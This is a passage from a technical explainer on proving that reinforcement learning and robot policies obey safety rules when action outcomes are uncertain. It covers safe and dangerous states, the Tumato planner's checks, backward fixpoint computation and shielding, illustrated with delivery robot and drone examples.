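# Guaranteeing that a policy keeps to safety rules when outcomes are uncertain

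## What a safety guarantee for a policy says

A policy specifies an agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state or after every history. The agent can be a robot, a drone or a piece of software, and a state describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. A safety guarantee for a policy is a proof that the policy keeps to a stated rule, such as "never hit a building", in a given model of the environment. Such proofs are hard because actions can go wrong. Wheels slip, wind pushes a drone sideways, or a gripper drops what it holds. The proof has to cover every foreseeable outcome, meaning every result of an action that the model lists as possible, intended or not.

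Control theorists, planning researchers and people who work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) have all worked on this problem, but they use different vocabularies and mean noticeably different things by "safe". The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the learning methods into those that adjust the reward, those that add a second "cost" signal and constrain it, and those that block bad actions while the agent is running.

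### A list of outcomes, or a probability for each

The simpler kind of model lists the possible outcomes of each action without giving their probabilities. Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, use a relation R(s, a, s′) that holds exactly when s′ is a possible outcome of action a in state s. In their running example, an old puzzle, one of two packages contains a bomb, and the agent can defuse it by dunking the package in a toilet. Dunking may or may not clog the toilet, so the model has two arrows for that action, one to a state with a clogged toilet and one to a state with a clear one.

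A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The name comes from the Markov property, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says holds when the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. If the past matters, the designer has to include the relevant part of it in the state.

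Getting from an MDP to a plain list is easy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it by keeping every next state of positive probability and dropping the probabilities:

F(s, a) = { s′ : p(s′ | s, a) > 0 }

Estimating the probabilities of the outcomes in F(s, a) takes data. Without probabilities, a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a one-in-two outcome, so a guarantee against everything in the set is strong and can be impossible to get. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons to work with sets anyway: there may be too little data to estimate the probabilities, or another party may be working against the agent. Its example is a delivery drone that flies north on a grid, where a southwest wind may push it into a building. In the MDP this happens with some probability 1 − p, while in the set-valued version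 the wind is the opponent in a two-player game and can pick the worst outcome every time.

Set-valued models can still contain a hidden assumption about luck. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes policies that reach their goal whatever the outcomes from policies that reach it only if every possible outcome eventually occurs when an action is repeated indefinitely. A robot that retries a failed grasp until it works has the second kind of policy. This "fairness" assumption is very useful for guaranteeing that a policy reaches its goal, but it doesn't help guarantee that the policy avoids harm, because it only excludes certain infinite runs and a crash takes finitely many steps.

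### Where the policy comes from

A planner computes the policy from the model. Cimatti and Roveri's planner works backwards from the goal. For a target set of states and an action, it finds every state in which the action is possible and *all* its outcomes land in the target set. They call this set of states the strong pre-image. In the bomb puzzle, the target is "bomb defused, toilet clear". Only flushing is sure to reach it in one step, because dunking might leave a clog. The planner takes the resulting larger set as its new target and repeats. After five rounds, the set contains every possible starting state, and the plan is to flush, dunk package 1, flush, dunk package 2, and flush. The plan is a fixed sequence because this agent cannot observe anything while it acts. If an agent can see its state, a planner can instead attach an action to each state, which gives a policy.

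When the aim is to collect reward, the planner needs to know what states and actions are worth. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. The value of an *action* in a state, which the literature writes Q(s, a), is the same sum if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and Q\* is the action value under optimal behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, describes value iteration, which starts from any guess V₀ and repeats

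V₍ₖ₊₁₎(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the next states s′. With γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the estimates converge, and the policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state is then optimal.

Reinforcement learning is for the case where nobody can hand the agent p(s′ | s, a). The agent acts, sees the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects its estimates. In Q-learning, a standard method, the correction is

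Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

with a small learning rate α. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ran this in a small grid with a goal worth +1, a cost of 0.1 per step and a square of lava. With probability 0.25 a random action overrode the agent's choice, and the agent itself tried a random action one time in ten in order to explore. All its estimates started at zero, so it had no reason to avoid the lava until it had been in it.

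*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that plain reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee during or after learning. A guarantee for a learned policy therefore has to specify when it holds. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, claims formal guarantees both throughout learning and at test time, but it assumes that the safety-relevant part of the environment's behaviour is already known.

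### Unsafe, dangerous and safe states

An unsafe state is one that breaks the safety rule, such as a drone being inside a building or a car touching a pedestrian. Designers can usually list these states, but the list is not enough, because a state that breaks no rule may still leave no way to avoid breaking one later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit anyone but is moving too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once.

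A dangerous state does not yet break the rule, but no policy starting from it can rule out reaching an unsafe state. A safe state is one from which some policy avoids unsafe states forever, whatever foreseeable outcomes occur. Every state of the model is exactly one of unsafe, dangerous or safe. A safe state requires only that such a policy exists, so a car at moderate speed is in a safe state even if its driver is about to floor the accelerator.

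The same set of safe states has different names in other papers. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls it the "winning region", a term from game theory, and *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls it the "viability kernel", a term from control theory.

A state can be dangerous without being "irrecoverable", the term Thomas and colleagues use for a state from which every sequence of actions ends in a violation. They assume that each action has exactly one outcome, which makes the two terms equivalent. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) applies the same definition to random outcomes, where the terms differ. Suppose every action in some state has a 1% chance of causing a crash and otherwise leads back to safety. The state is dangerous because no policy can rule out a crash, but it is not irrecoverable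 because a crash is not inevitable. That paper's definition would therefore count the state as safe, which makes a guarantee of staying in "safe" states much weaker.

### Testing actions, or ranking them

An action is safe if all its foreseeable outcomes are safe states. This is stricter than requiring that no outcome be unsafe, because it also excludes actions that might lead to a dangerous state.

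The definition gives the per-action guarantee, which comes from separately testing each action the policy may take before the agent takes it. The test covers only one step, but it protects the agent indefinitely because a safe action in a safe state always leads to a safe state. That state has at least one safe action, namely whatever the policy that avoids unsafe states forever would do there, so the agent never gets stuck. One step is enough because the classification of states as safe or unsafe already accounts for what can happen later. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), which calls safe states "controllable", states that at least one action is available from a controllable state and that all available actions lead to a controllable state. A shield is a component that uses a model of the environment to block or replace actions that fail a safety test,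 and it can apply the test while the agent is still learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that removes the unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses.

The alternative is to leave every action available and make the unsafe ones unattractive. A dominance condition is a condition under which, in every safe state, each safe action has a higher value than each unsafe one:

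Q\*(s, a) > Q\*(s, b) for every safe state s, safe action a and unsafe action b

An optimal policy takes a highest-valued action in each state, so under this condition it takes only safe actions. Designers usually try to meet this condition by penalizing the policy for reaching an unsafe state.

It goes by several names. Thomas and colleagues prove it for actions with a single outcome, within a "reward penalty framework". *When to Ask for Help* (2022) adapts that framework to states an agent cannot escape. The aim is to make every action leading to them "worse" than the rest. Massiani and colleagues make one comparison for the whole system. Their "zeroth-order condition" requires the most an agent could gain by leaving the safe states to be less than the least it could get by staying, which implies the inequality in each state. They reserve the term "safe value function" for a value function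 whose optimal policies all stay safe and earn as much as any safe policy can.

The dominance condition is stronger than an optimal policy needs, since it would be enough for the *best* safe action to have a higher value than every unsafe one. The extra strength helps when the policy is slightly off. In a state with two safe actions, a policy that takes the second-best action still takes a safe one. But the condition is about true optimal values, and a half-trained agent's estimates can be arbitrarily far from them, so unlike the test on each action, it gives no guarantee about behaviour during training.

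### Three claims that sound alike

In its weakest sense, "this policy is safe" can mean that the next state obeys the rule, which a one-step check against the list of unsafe states can establish. The speeding car passes this check at every moment until the last one. More generally, Massiani and colleagues point out that a controller told only to avoid failure at each step may reach a state where it can no longer do so.

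A safety guarantee can also mean that the policy never reaches an unsafe state, whichever foreseeable outcomes occur. If the agent starts in a safe state, the per-action guarantee ensures this, and a dominance condition ensures it for an optimal policy.

A safety guarantee can also mean that the policy reaches an unsafe state with probability at most some risk threshold. This claim requires an MDP, since a list of outcomes contains no probabilities. It also requires a starting state and a period of time. A robot with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident on each delivery has about a 63% chance of at least one accident in 1,000 deliveries, and over an unlimited future the chance is 1. If the threshold is zero, the guarantee means that the policy never reaches an unsafe state, at least in a model with finitely many states, because any route to an unsafe state has finitely many steps,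 each with positive probability, so the whole route has positive probability.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use yet another definition, under which a safe policy is one that *minimises* the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their "Minmax penalty", a close relative of the dominance conditions, is meant to ensure that a policy achieves this minimum. Minimising risk is a reasonable goal in a bad situation, but it sets no upper limit on the risk. If the lowest achievable probability is 0.4, a policy that ends in an unsafe state four times in ten is safe by this definition.

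These claims apply only to the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shield that keeps an agent out of every state marked "collision". The shield cannot ensure that the vision system recognised the object the agent could hit.

### A delivery robot

A small example shows how these claims and methods differ. A robot starts each delivery in a hall and can take either a detour, which always works, or a ledge, which gives a higher reward but sometimes puts the robot on a wet ramp.

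| State | Action | Outcome and probability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall | Detour | delivery, then back in the hall: 1 | 6 |
| Hall | Ledge | ledge's end: 0.9; wet ramp: 0.1 | none |
| Ledge's end | Forward | delivery, then back in the hall: 1 | 10 |
| Wet ramp | Back | hall: 0.8; fall: 0.2 | none |
| Wet ramp | Forward | delivery, then back in the hall: 0.5; fall: 0.5 | 10 for a delivery |
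| Fall | (none) | the robot stays there | none |

The fall is the only unsafe state, and it is final. Only deliveries bring a reward. The designer still has to choose the discount factor and any penalty for falling.

The table describes an MDP. Without the probabilities, "ledge" has the outcome set {ledge's end, wet ramp}, and on the ramp "back" and "forward" both have the set {hall, fall}. The two ramp actions therefore can't be distinguished by risk in a set-valued model, although one is two and a half times as likely to end in a fall. Because each delivery puts the robot back in the hall, "the robot never falls" covers an unlimited number of deliveries. A бound such as "the robot falls with probability at most 0.05" has no definite meaning until the number of deliveries or steps is specified.

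## Writing the safety rules and listing each action's outcomes

Before anyone can prove that a policy is safe, a designer has to write down the safety rules and the foreseeable outcomes of every action. One example is Tumato, a planning program for robots, whose original 2017 version assumed that every action has a single outcome. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) extended it to actions that can go wrong.

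The extended Tumato lists each action's possible outcomes without probabilities. Vermaelen and Holvoet argue that unintended outcomes happen too sporadically for anyone to estimate their probabilities accurately. They concede that an MDP would be the better choice if someone could.

### Nominal and alternative effects

The example is a battery-powered robot that carries workpieces between workstations in a demonstration factory, where it shares the floor with people. A conveyor belt on top of the robot loads and unloads the workpieces. The designer describes the robot's state with four variables: its location (corridor, charger, workstation 1 or workstation 2), its battery (low or ok), its load (loaded or free) and its conveyor (on or off). That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states.

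The robot has eight actions. For each one the designer gives the preconditions, one *nominal effect*, which is the intended result, and any number of *alternative effects*, which are unintended results that may occur instead. Four of the eight look like this:

| Action | Precondition | Nominal effect | Alternative effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move to workstation 1 | in the corridor | at workstation 1 | still in the corridor |
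| Move to workstation 2 | in the corridor | at workstation 2 | none |
| Receive workpiece | at workstation 1, free | loaded, conveyor on | free, conveyor on; or free, conveyor off |
| Stop conveyor | conveyor on | conveyor off | none |

The robot may fail to reach workstation 1 because something blocks or occupies it. An oddly shaped workpiece may get stuck during loading, and one that is too heavy may jam the whole conveyor. Any variable not listed in an effect keeps its value.

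The designer also ranks the goals. A robot should charge if its battery is low, otherwise deliver its workpiece if it is carrying one, and otherwise fetch one. Tumato plans towards these goals using only nominal effects, since a plan shouldn't need an accident to succeed, but it uses all the effects when it checks safety.

For each of the 32 states, Tumato builds a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a general-purpose solver looks for values that meet a set of conditions. The values are the actions over the next few steps (at most five here), and the conditions encode the preconditions, effects, rules and goals. Tumato keeps only the first step of the resulting plan as the policy's entry for that state. It does all of this before the robot starts moving. If an alternative effect occurs, the robot looks up the entry for the state it is now in.

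Goals are planned using nominal effects, so guaranteeing that the robot reaches them requires a fairness assumption like the one Rodriguez and colleagues study. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2025) argue in *LTL Semantics for Tumato* that each entry's nominal effect brings the robot closer to its goal, so a robot that never arrives must keep returning to some state where the nominal effect never occurs. They assume that this doesn't happen. A robot too weak to climb a hill would violate the assumption, and the designer would have to change the model or the robot. If the assumption fails, the robot may not complete its deliveries, but it will still keep to the safety rules.

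### Rules about actions and rules about states

In the factory, the conveyor must be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger, because a running conveyor there could drop workpieces and endanger people. The original Tumato could express this only through *reaction rules*, which force or forbid an action when some condition holds. The designer has to write that:

- in the corridor or at the charger with the conveyor on, the robot must stop the conveyor;
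- in the corridor or at the charger with the conveyor off, it must not receive or deliver a workpiece;
- with the conveyor on, it must not make any move that could end in the corridor or at the charger.

The last of these has to include "move to workstation 1", because a blocked workstation leaves the robot in the corridor. The designer also has to revisit the list whenever someone adds an action that moves the robot or starts the conveyor.

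A *state rule* constrains the resulting states instead, and leaves it to the planner to work out which actions could break it:

location is corridor or charger ⇒ conveyor is off

Vermaelen and Holvoet claim that their approach needs an order of magnitude fewer rules. Their published specification doesn't quite show this. In it, one state rule replaces three reaction rules, with a comment that more are probably needed. The saving should grow with the number of locations, though. State rules may also cover situations the designer never thought of, which seems to me the better argument for them.

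A designer usually decides what to prohibit by doing a hazard analysis, since neither kind of rule helps with that decision. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) proposes a way to generate formal rules automatically from the results of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established risk analysis technique. The online bibliography *Jan Vermaelen* lists a 2024 conference paper on connecting STPA to formal rules, *Advancing Safe Robot Behavior by Formalizing STPA with Tumato*.

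### The next-state check

Tumato allows an action in a state only if every possible effect satisfies every state rule. With F(s, a) for the set of possible next states, nominal and alternative together, the test is

allowed(a, s) ⇔ every s′ in F(s, a) satisfies every state rule

Suppose the robot is at workstation 2 with its conveyor on and needs to fetch a workpiece from workstation 1. Moving to the corridor fails the test because the robot would be there with its conveyor running, but stopping the conveyor passes. Without the state rule, Tumato would have sent the robot into the corridor without stopping the conveyor, since it has to run again at workstation 1 anyway.

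Tumato can select several actions at once if they don't need the same resource. Stopping the conveyor and driving off use different resources (the conveyor and the motors), but either action could take effect first. If the robot moves first, it will be in the corridor with the conveyor on. Tumato therefore requires every outcome of every selected action to be safe by itself, so the policy's entry contains only "stop conveyor".

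After the first effect, the robot looks up its new state and acts on that entry, as Vermaelen and Holvoet explain in the 2025 paper. But two effects that arrive together can still break a rule. For example, if a rule allows only one of a robot's two arms inside a shared workspace, moving either arm in passes the test, but the robot breaks the rule if both arrive at the same moment. The paper's remedy is to give actions that interfere with each other a shared resource so that Tumato never selects both, but the designer has to notice the interference first.

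The test also checks only the states in which actions end. In the 2025 paper, a second robot carries objects from a pickup point to a drop-off point and must never be in the corridor with an unsecured object. The nominal effect of its move takes it directly from one point to the other, and the corridor appears only as an alternative effect, when the move stops partway. Because of that alternative effect, Tumato blocks the move when the object is unsecured. If the designer had left the effect out, the robot could drive the length of the corridor with an unsecured object and still pass the test.

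### What the experiments measured

Vermaelen and Holvoet report preliminary timings for two models on a 1.6 GHz dual-core processor. Planning took 2 to 3 seconds for the factory model, which has 32 states and 8 actions, and about 75 seconds for a larger model with 2,688 states and 18 actions. The larger model has 84 times as many states but took roughly 25 to 37 times as long, which is encouraging, although every extra on/off variable doubles the number of states. As the solver ran, the number of constraints grew from 518 to 5,266 for the small model and from 1,130 to 5,545 for the larger one. Vermaelen and Holvoet warn that planning slows down when Tumato has to search for the *best* way to restore safety, especially with longer plans or more unsafe states.

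These numbers measure the planner's speed, not whether the designer listed the right outcomes, how often a real robot breaks a rule, or how Tumato compares with other planners.

In a later experiment with human participants, *An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations*, Vermaelen and Holvoet (2025) compared Tumato with robot programs that people with varying experience in computer science had written in their own way. They concluded that the participants' methods offered some flexibility in development but lacked Tumato's rigorous guarantees. The lack of guarantees is close to true by definition, since an ordinary program doesn't come with a proof. The study also has the usual weakness of researchers evaluating their own tool.

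### An allowed action that leads to a dead end

The delivery robot from the previous section shows what a next-state check can miss. Its only state rule is that the robot has not fallen. In the hall, "ledge" can lead to the ledge's end or the wet ramp. The robot has not fallen in either place, so the check allows the action. But on the ramp, both "back" and "forward" can end in a fall, so the check allows neither. The check therefore allowed an action that can lead to a dangerous state, the ramp.

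Tumato catches this by also requiring the policy to be complete, with an entry for every valid state. The valid states are all combinations of the variables except those the designer has ruled out. The ramp can't have an entry, so Tumato returns no policy and reports to the designer which state caused the problem.

With this requirement, the next-state check gives the full per-action guarantee if every valid state has an allowed action and every outcome of the policy's actions is a valid state. The robot then never runs out of allowed actions, so every valid state that obeys the rules is a safe state.

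Conversely, if any valid state is dangerous, at least one valid state that obeys the rules has no allowed action, because otherwise all valid states that obey the rules would be safe. So Tumato can return a policy only for a model without dangerous states. The factory robot's model has none, because the robot can drive anywhere without breaking the rule when the conveyor is off, and can always stop the conveyor when it is on.

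This requirement is strict. A delivery robot that always takes the detour never falls, but Tumato still rejects the model because of a ramp the robot would never visit. Tumato would also reject the model because of the fall, which no action can undo.

### Ruling states out by assumption

To get a policy anyway, the designer can add assumptions that exclude such states from the valid ones. Vermaelen and Holvoet do this in a 5 by 5 grid whose outer cells are unsafe, perhaps because they are next to stairs. A robot that can drift off course has to cross the grid. Many cells have no allowed action, so Tumato finds no policy until the designer excludes them. The paper leaves open how to model these assumptions. But the formal test compares outcomes only with the state rules, so an action doesn't fail for leading to an excluded cell that obeys those rules.

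How much this matters depends on the drift. Suppose a move to the right always ends in the next column, but possibly one row too high or too low, and moves in the other directions drift in the same way. The start is in the middle of the left side of the inner 3 by 3 block, and the destination is in the middle of its right side. The four corners of the inner block have no allowed action, since every move from a corner could end in an outer cell. If the designer excludes the corners, the robot can still plan to go right to the centre and right again to the destination, but the second move can drift into either of the right-hand corners. No other route avoids this risk, because the only other inner cells next to the destination are those two corners. The policy therefore keeps to the rules only if the robot doesn't drift on its last move, even though the designer has listed that drift as a possible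 outcome.

The same thing happens to the delivery robot if its designer excludes the wet ramp. "Ledge" still passes the next-state check, so Tumato can use it. One ledge trip in ten then ends on the ramp, where the policy has no entry and every available action risks a fall. Over ten ledge trips, the robot has about a 65% chance of reaching the ramp at least once.

An exclusion is harmless if no action in the policy can lead to the excluded state. The designer can ensure this by writing a state rule that forbids that state. With the rule "the robot is not on the wet ramp", the action "ledge" fails the check and only the detour remains. In a larger model, a new rule could leave another state with no allowed actions, and the designer would have to forbid that state too and check again. Computing the safe states backwards from the unsafe ones automates this process.

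In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) propose that an assumption is legitimate only if the environment has some way to make it true whatever the agent does. "The robot never leaves the hall" fails this test because the robot can take the ledge. "The robot is never on the wet ramp" passes because every ledge trip could turn out well. The test excludes assumptions that the agent can break by its own choice, but not ones that are merely optimistic.

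### Recovery in one step

The next-state check applies whether or not the current state obeys the rules. Vermaelen and Holvoet write a state rule b as GXb in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. G means "at every moment" and X means "in the next state". So a robot that is already breaking a rule must have an action that is certain to restore safety in one step.

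If several such actions exist, Tumato picks the one with the lowest cost, which in the factory is a rough duration. For a robot in the corridor with its conveyor on and a low battery, the policy's entry is "stop conveyor", with a duration of 1. Driving to workstation 2 would also have restored safety, but with a duration of 10. The 2023 paper wrongly says that driving to the charger would have worked too. The conveyor would still be running there, which breaks the paper's own state rule.

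Requiring certainty in one step makes the method brittle. The factory specification assumes that "stop conveyor" never fails. Suppose the designer adds a second possible outcome, in which the conveyor keeps running. When the robot is at the charger with the conveyor on, it can try to stop the conveyor, charge, or move to the corridor, but each action may leave it in a forbidden place with the conveyor running. No action meets the requirement, so Tumato returns no policy for the entire factory, even though pressing the switch again would probably stop the conveyor.

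*Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments* (2023), Vermaelen's summary of his doctoral work, leaves recovery over several steps, a question that came up in the factory case study, for future research. He also suggests weighting rules by severity. Both were still future work in the 2025 paper on temporal logic. That paper contrasts Tumato, which produces no behaviour if it can't guarantee safety, with planners by Tumova and colleagues that look for the behaviour that violates the rules least.

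### Outcomes nobody listed

Vermaelen and Holvoet say that an action's alternative effects come from experts or from running the robot for a long time and seeing what goes wrong. Either source can miss an effect. They accept that safety can't be guaranteed against unforeseen events, because an external force might put the robot directly into an unsafe state.

A complete policy still helps in many of these cases. No action in the factory specification has a low battery as an effect, so a battery running down is an unlisted outcome. The robot can still respond because the policy has entries for every state with a low battery. If an electrical fault switches on the conveyor in the corridor, the robot breaks the rule, but the policy's action for that state is to stop the conveyor.

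Whether Tumato detects an omission depends on what the designer forgot. If the delivery robot's designer includes the wet ramp as a state but forgets that "ledge" can lead there, Tumato still reports that the ramp has no allowed action, because it checks every valid state, reachable or not. If the designer leaves out the ramp entirely, "ledge" appears reliable and Tumato reports no problem.

The policy also depends on identifying the current state correctly. A separate monitoring module translates sensor readings into discrete values such as "conveyor off", and Vermaelen and Holvoet say that needing such values is a main limitation of their approach. If the module reports that the conveyor is off while it is still running, the robot follows the entry for the wrong state and may drive into the corridor.

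## Computing which actions keep the policy safe for ever

The next-state check lets the delivery robot take "ledge", which can leave it on the wet ramp with no allowed action. A shield with an absolute guarantee avoids this because it is based on a calculation that covers the robot's whole future. Before the robot moves, a program sorts every state of the model into safe, dangerous or unsafe. The shield then blocks any action that could take the robot out of the safe states.

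The calculation treats the environment as an opponent that picks the outcome of each action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, and wins if it goes on for ever without reaching one. To win, the agent must cope with every outcome listed as possible, so the same guarantee covers a gust of wind, a slipping wheel and a real adversary.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

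Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. Each round adds the states in which every action may lead into the set:

D₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Dₖ ∪ { s : for every action a available in s, F(s, a) contains a state in Dₖ }

The program stops when a round adds no states to the set. This final set, called a fixpoint, contains the unsafe states and the dangerous ones, and every other state is safe. A state is dangerous only if all its actions are risky, because otherwise the agent could choose a safe one. An action is risky if any of its possible outcomes is bad.

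For the delivery robot, D₀ contains only the fall. In the first round, the program adds the wet ramp, because both "back" and "forward" can end in a fall there. It doesn't add the hall, because "detour" always leads back to the hall, or the ledge's end, because "forward" from there also leads to the hall. In the second round, "ledge" is risky because it can lead to the ramp, which is now in the set, but the hall still has "detour". This round adds no states, so the program stops. The hall and the ledge's end are safe, the ramp is dangerous, and the shield blocks "ledge" in the hall. The robot therefore always takes the detour, at 6 per delivery.

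Tumato rejected this same model, but the backward calculation can handle it because the calculation allows dangerous states to exist and keeps the agent away from them.

In larger models, a state can be unsafe even when the violation is several steps away. In the delivery drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, one cell is next to two building cells, and from there the drone can fly north or east. The wind can turn either move into a collision, so the first round adds that cell to the unsafe set. Later rounds add cells from which the wind can force a collision in two or three steps.

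The running time is linear in the size of the model's graph (its states, actions and arrows together) if the program handles each arrow only once. To do this, the program keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that still look safe. When a state joins the set, the program follows the arrows into it backwards and finds the actions they belong to. It crosses off each of these actions that is not already crossed off, and lowers the count of the state where that action is available by one. A state whose count reaches zero also joins the set. Checking every state again in every round would take longer.

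### Why blocking one step at a time is enough

The program has found a set W of safe states. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in W, and the shield allows exactly the safe actions.

If the agent starts in W and takes only allowed actions, it never reaches an unsafe state. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The agent is in W at step 0. If it is in W at step t, it has at least one allowed action, because otherwise the program would have added its state to the dangerous ones. By the definition of "allowed", every foreseeable outcome of an allowed action leads to a state in W, so the agent is in W at step t + 1. The agent is therefore in W at every step, and W contains no unsafe state.

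The argument holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, even if the agent is a half-trained neural network or a random number generator. The guarantee can therefore hold from the first step of training.

The proof would also work for a shield that blocked far too much. This one doesn't, because the states outside W are all dangerous or unsafe. If a state joined the set in round k, every action there has some outcome that leads to a state that joined earlier, so the opponent can bring the agent at least one round closer to D₀ at each step. Whatever policy the agent follows, some possible run therefore reaches an unsafe state within k steps.

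The shield does not change any policy that never reaches an unsafe state, whichever foreseeable outcomes occur. If it blocked one of such a policy's actions in a situation the policy can reach, that action would have an outcome outside W. From there the opponent can force an unsafe state whatever the policy does next, so the policy would not be safe. Therefore no shield that guarantees safety can be more permissive.

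*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) states the two properties together for a risk threshold of zero. It also proves that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, no shield has both properties in some models.

"Safe" in this argument means safe in the model. If the designer's model includes a slip that never happens on the real ledge, the shield blocks a harmless policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* proves that, for every blocked action, some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far has a non-zero probability of a violation, but the agent's actual environment may be a different one.

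### Rules that depend on the past

Some rules concern a sequence of states. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres each second. To limit wear, the controller must keep the valve in each new position for at least three seconds.

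A program can't determine from the water level alone whether closing the valve now would break the last rule. So the designer translates the rules into an automaton, a small machine that records the relevant history, such as how long the valve has been open. Pairing each automaton state with each state of the tank model gives a game with 602 states, and the backward calculation runs on these pairs as before.

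The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with nothing flowing out, would add 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can lower the level by 3 litres. The agent's task was to save heating energy, and the designer didn't know how energy use depends on the water level. Computing the shield didn't require that information, so the agent was free to learn it.

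A deadline such as "reach the target within 30 minutes" also fits this scheme, because a late drone breaks it at a definite moment, when the 30 minutes run out. "Reach the target eventually" doesn't fit, because no finite flight proves that the drone will never arrive. A shield can stop the drone from draining its battery on the way, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that reaching the target depends on an assumption about the agent, for instance that it keeps trying every action the shield allows.

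### From supervisory control to learning agents

Control theorists developed most of these ideas long before anyone applied them to learning. In the supervisory control theory that Ramadge and Wonham published in 1987, a high-level controller disables some of the actions of a lower-level one. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed the shield in 2015 as an attachment for reactive systems, which are programs or circuits that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues then used the shield during the training of a reinforcement learner, in a paper circulated in 2017 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method for continuous systems, using a theorem prover.

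### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action but replaces unsafe choices with safe ones.

Pre-shields and post-shields are interchangeable for safety, but they differ in what the agent learns. Heck and colleagues show how to convert each into the other. A post-shield becomes a pre-shield if it offers the agent exactly the actions it would have left unchanged, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield if it replaces any action missing from its list with a safe one. When a policy picks actions at random, their standard replacement sets the probabilities of the unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest.

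With a pre-shield, the agent in effect learns in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. The learning algorithm has to accept a changing list of allowed actions, called a mask. Versions of popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning can do this. If the rules depend on the past, the agent should also see the state of the shield's automaton. Otherwise the allowed actions at a given water level will seem to change for no reason.

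A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. However, it complicates how an agent learns from rewards. Suppose the delivery robot chooses "ledge", the shield executes "detour" instead, and the agent receives a reward of 6. The agent can credit "detour" with that reward, but it is unclear what it should record for "ledge". Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options.

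The agent can record a punishment for the action "ledge" and learn to avoid it without ever stepping onto the ledge. But learning may be incomplete, so the final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid every unsafe action, and the shield has to stay on after training.

Alternatively, the agent can credit "ledge" with the 6 as well. Both actions in the hall then always bring 6 and a return to the hall, so their estimated values converge to the same number and the agent has no reason to prefer either. This is harmless while the shield is in place, but if someone removes it after training, the robot may well walk out onto the ledge.

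*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action instead of the chosen one. If the agent does only that, its estimate for "ledge" in a simple table of values never changes, so whether it keeps choosing "ledge" depends on the estimate's initial value. Under all of these schemes, the guarantee therefore applies to the policy and the shield together, and a designer who wants to deploy the policy alone has to check it separately.

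When the shield rejects an action, the simplest replacement is a fixed action such as braking, but this can keep the agent from exploring. The shield can instead pick the safe action most similar to the agent's choice, or the one with the highest estimated value. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions and the shield take the first safe one. The agent can then make several updates in a single step, one for each rejected action and one for the action it took.

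In the experiments in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete switching, and the ones tested included a bouncing ball, a cruise control and an oil pump. The pre-shield was active during training and the post-shield was added only afterwards, so the result favours training with the shield on. It is weaker evidence on whether masking unsafe actions beats replacing them when both methods run from the start.

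Neither kind of shield stops a learning algorithm from converging as long as the restrictions or corrections don't change over time, because the shield and the environment together then form an ordinary MDP.

### Two experiments against an opponent

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues tested an absolute pre-shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025). In a grid world, a learning agent flies a drone carrying a package to a target and has to avoid buildings and a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone actively tries to collide with the first. The agent is rewarded for reaching the target and penalized for collisions and, slightly, for each step. The researchers trained it using the maskable version of PPO with default settings, compared it with an unshielded agent, and averaged the results over five runs.

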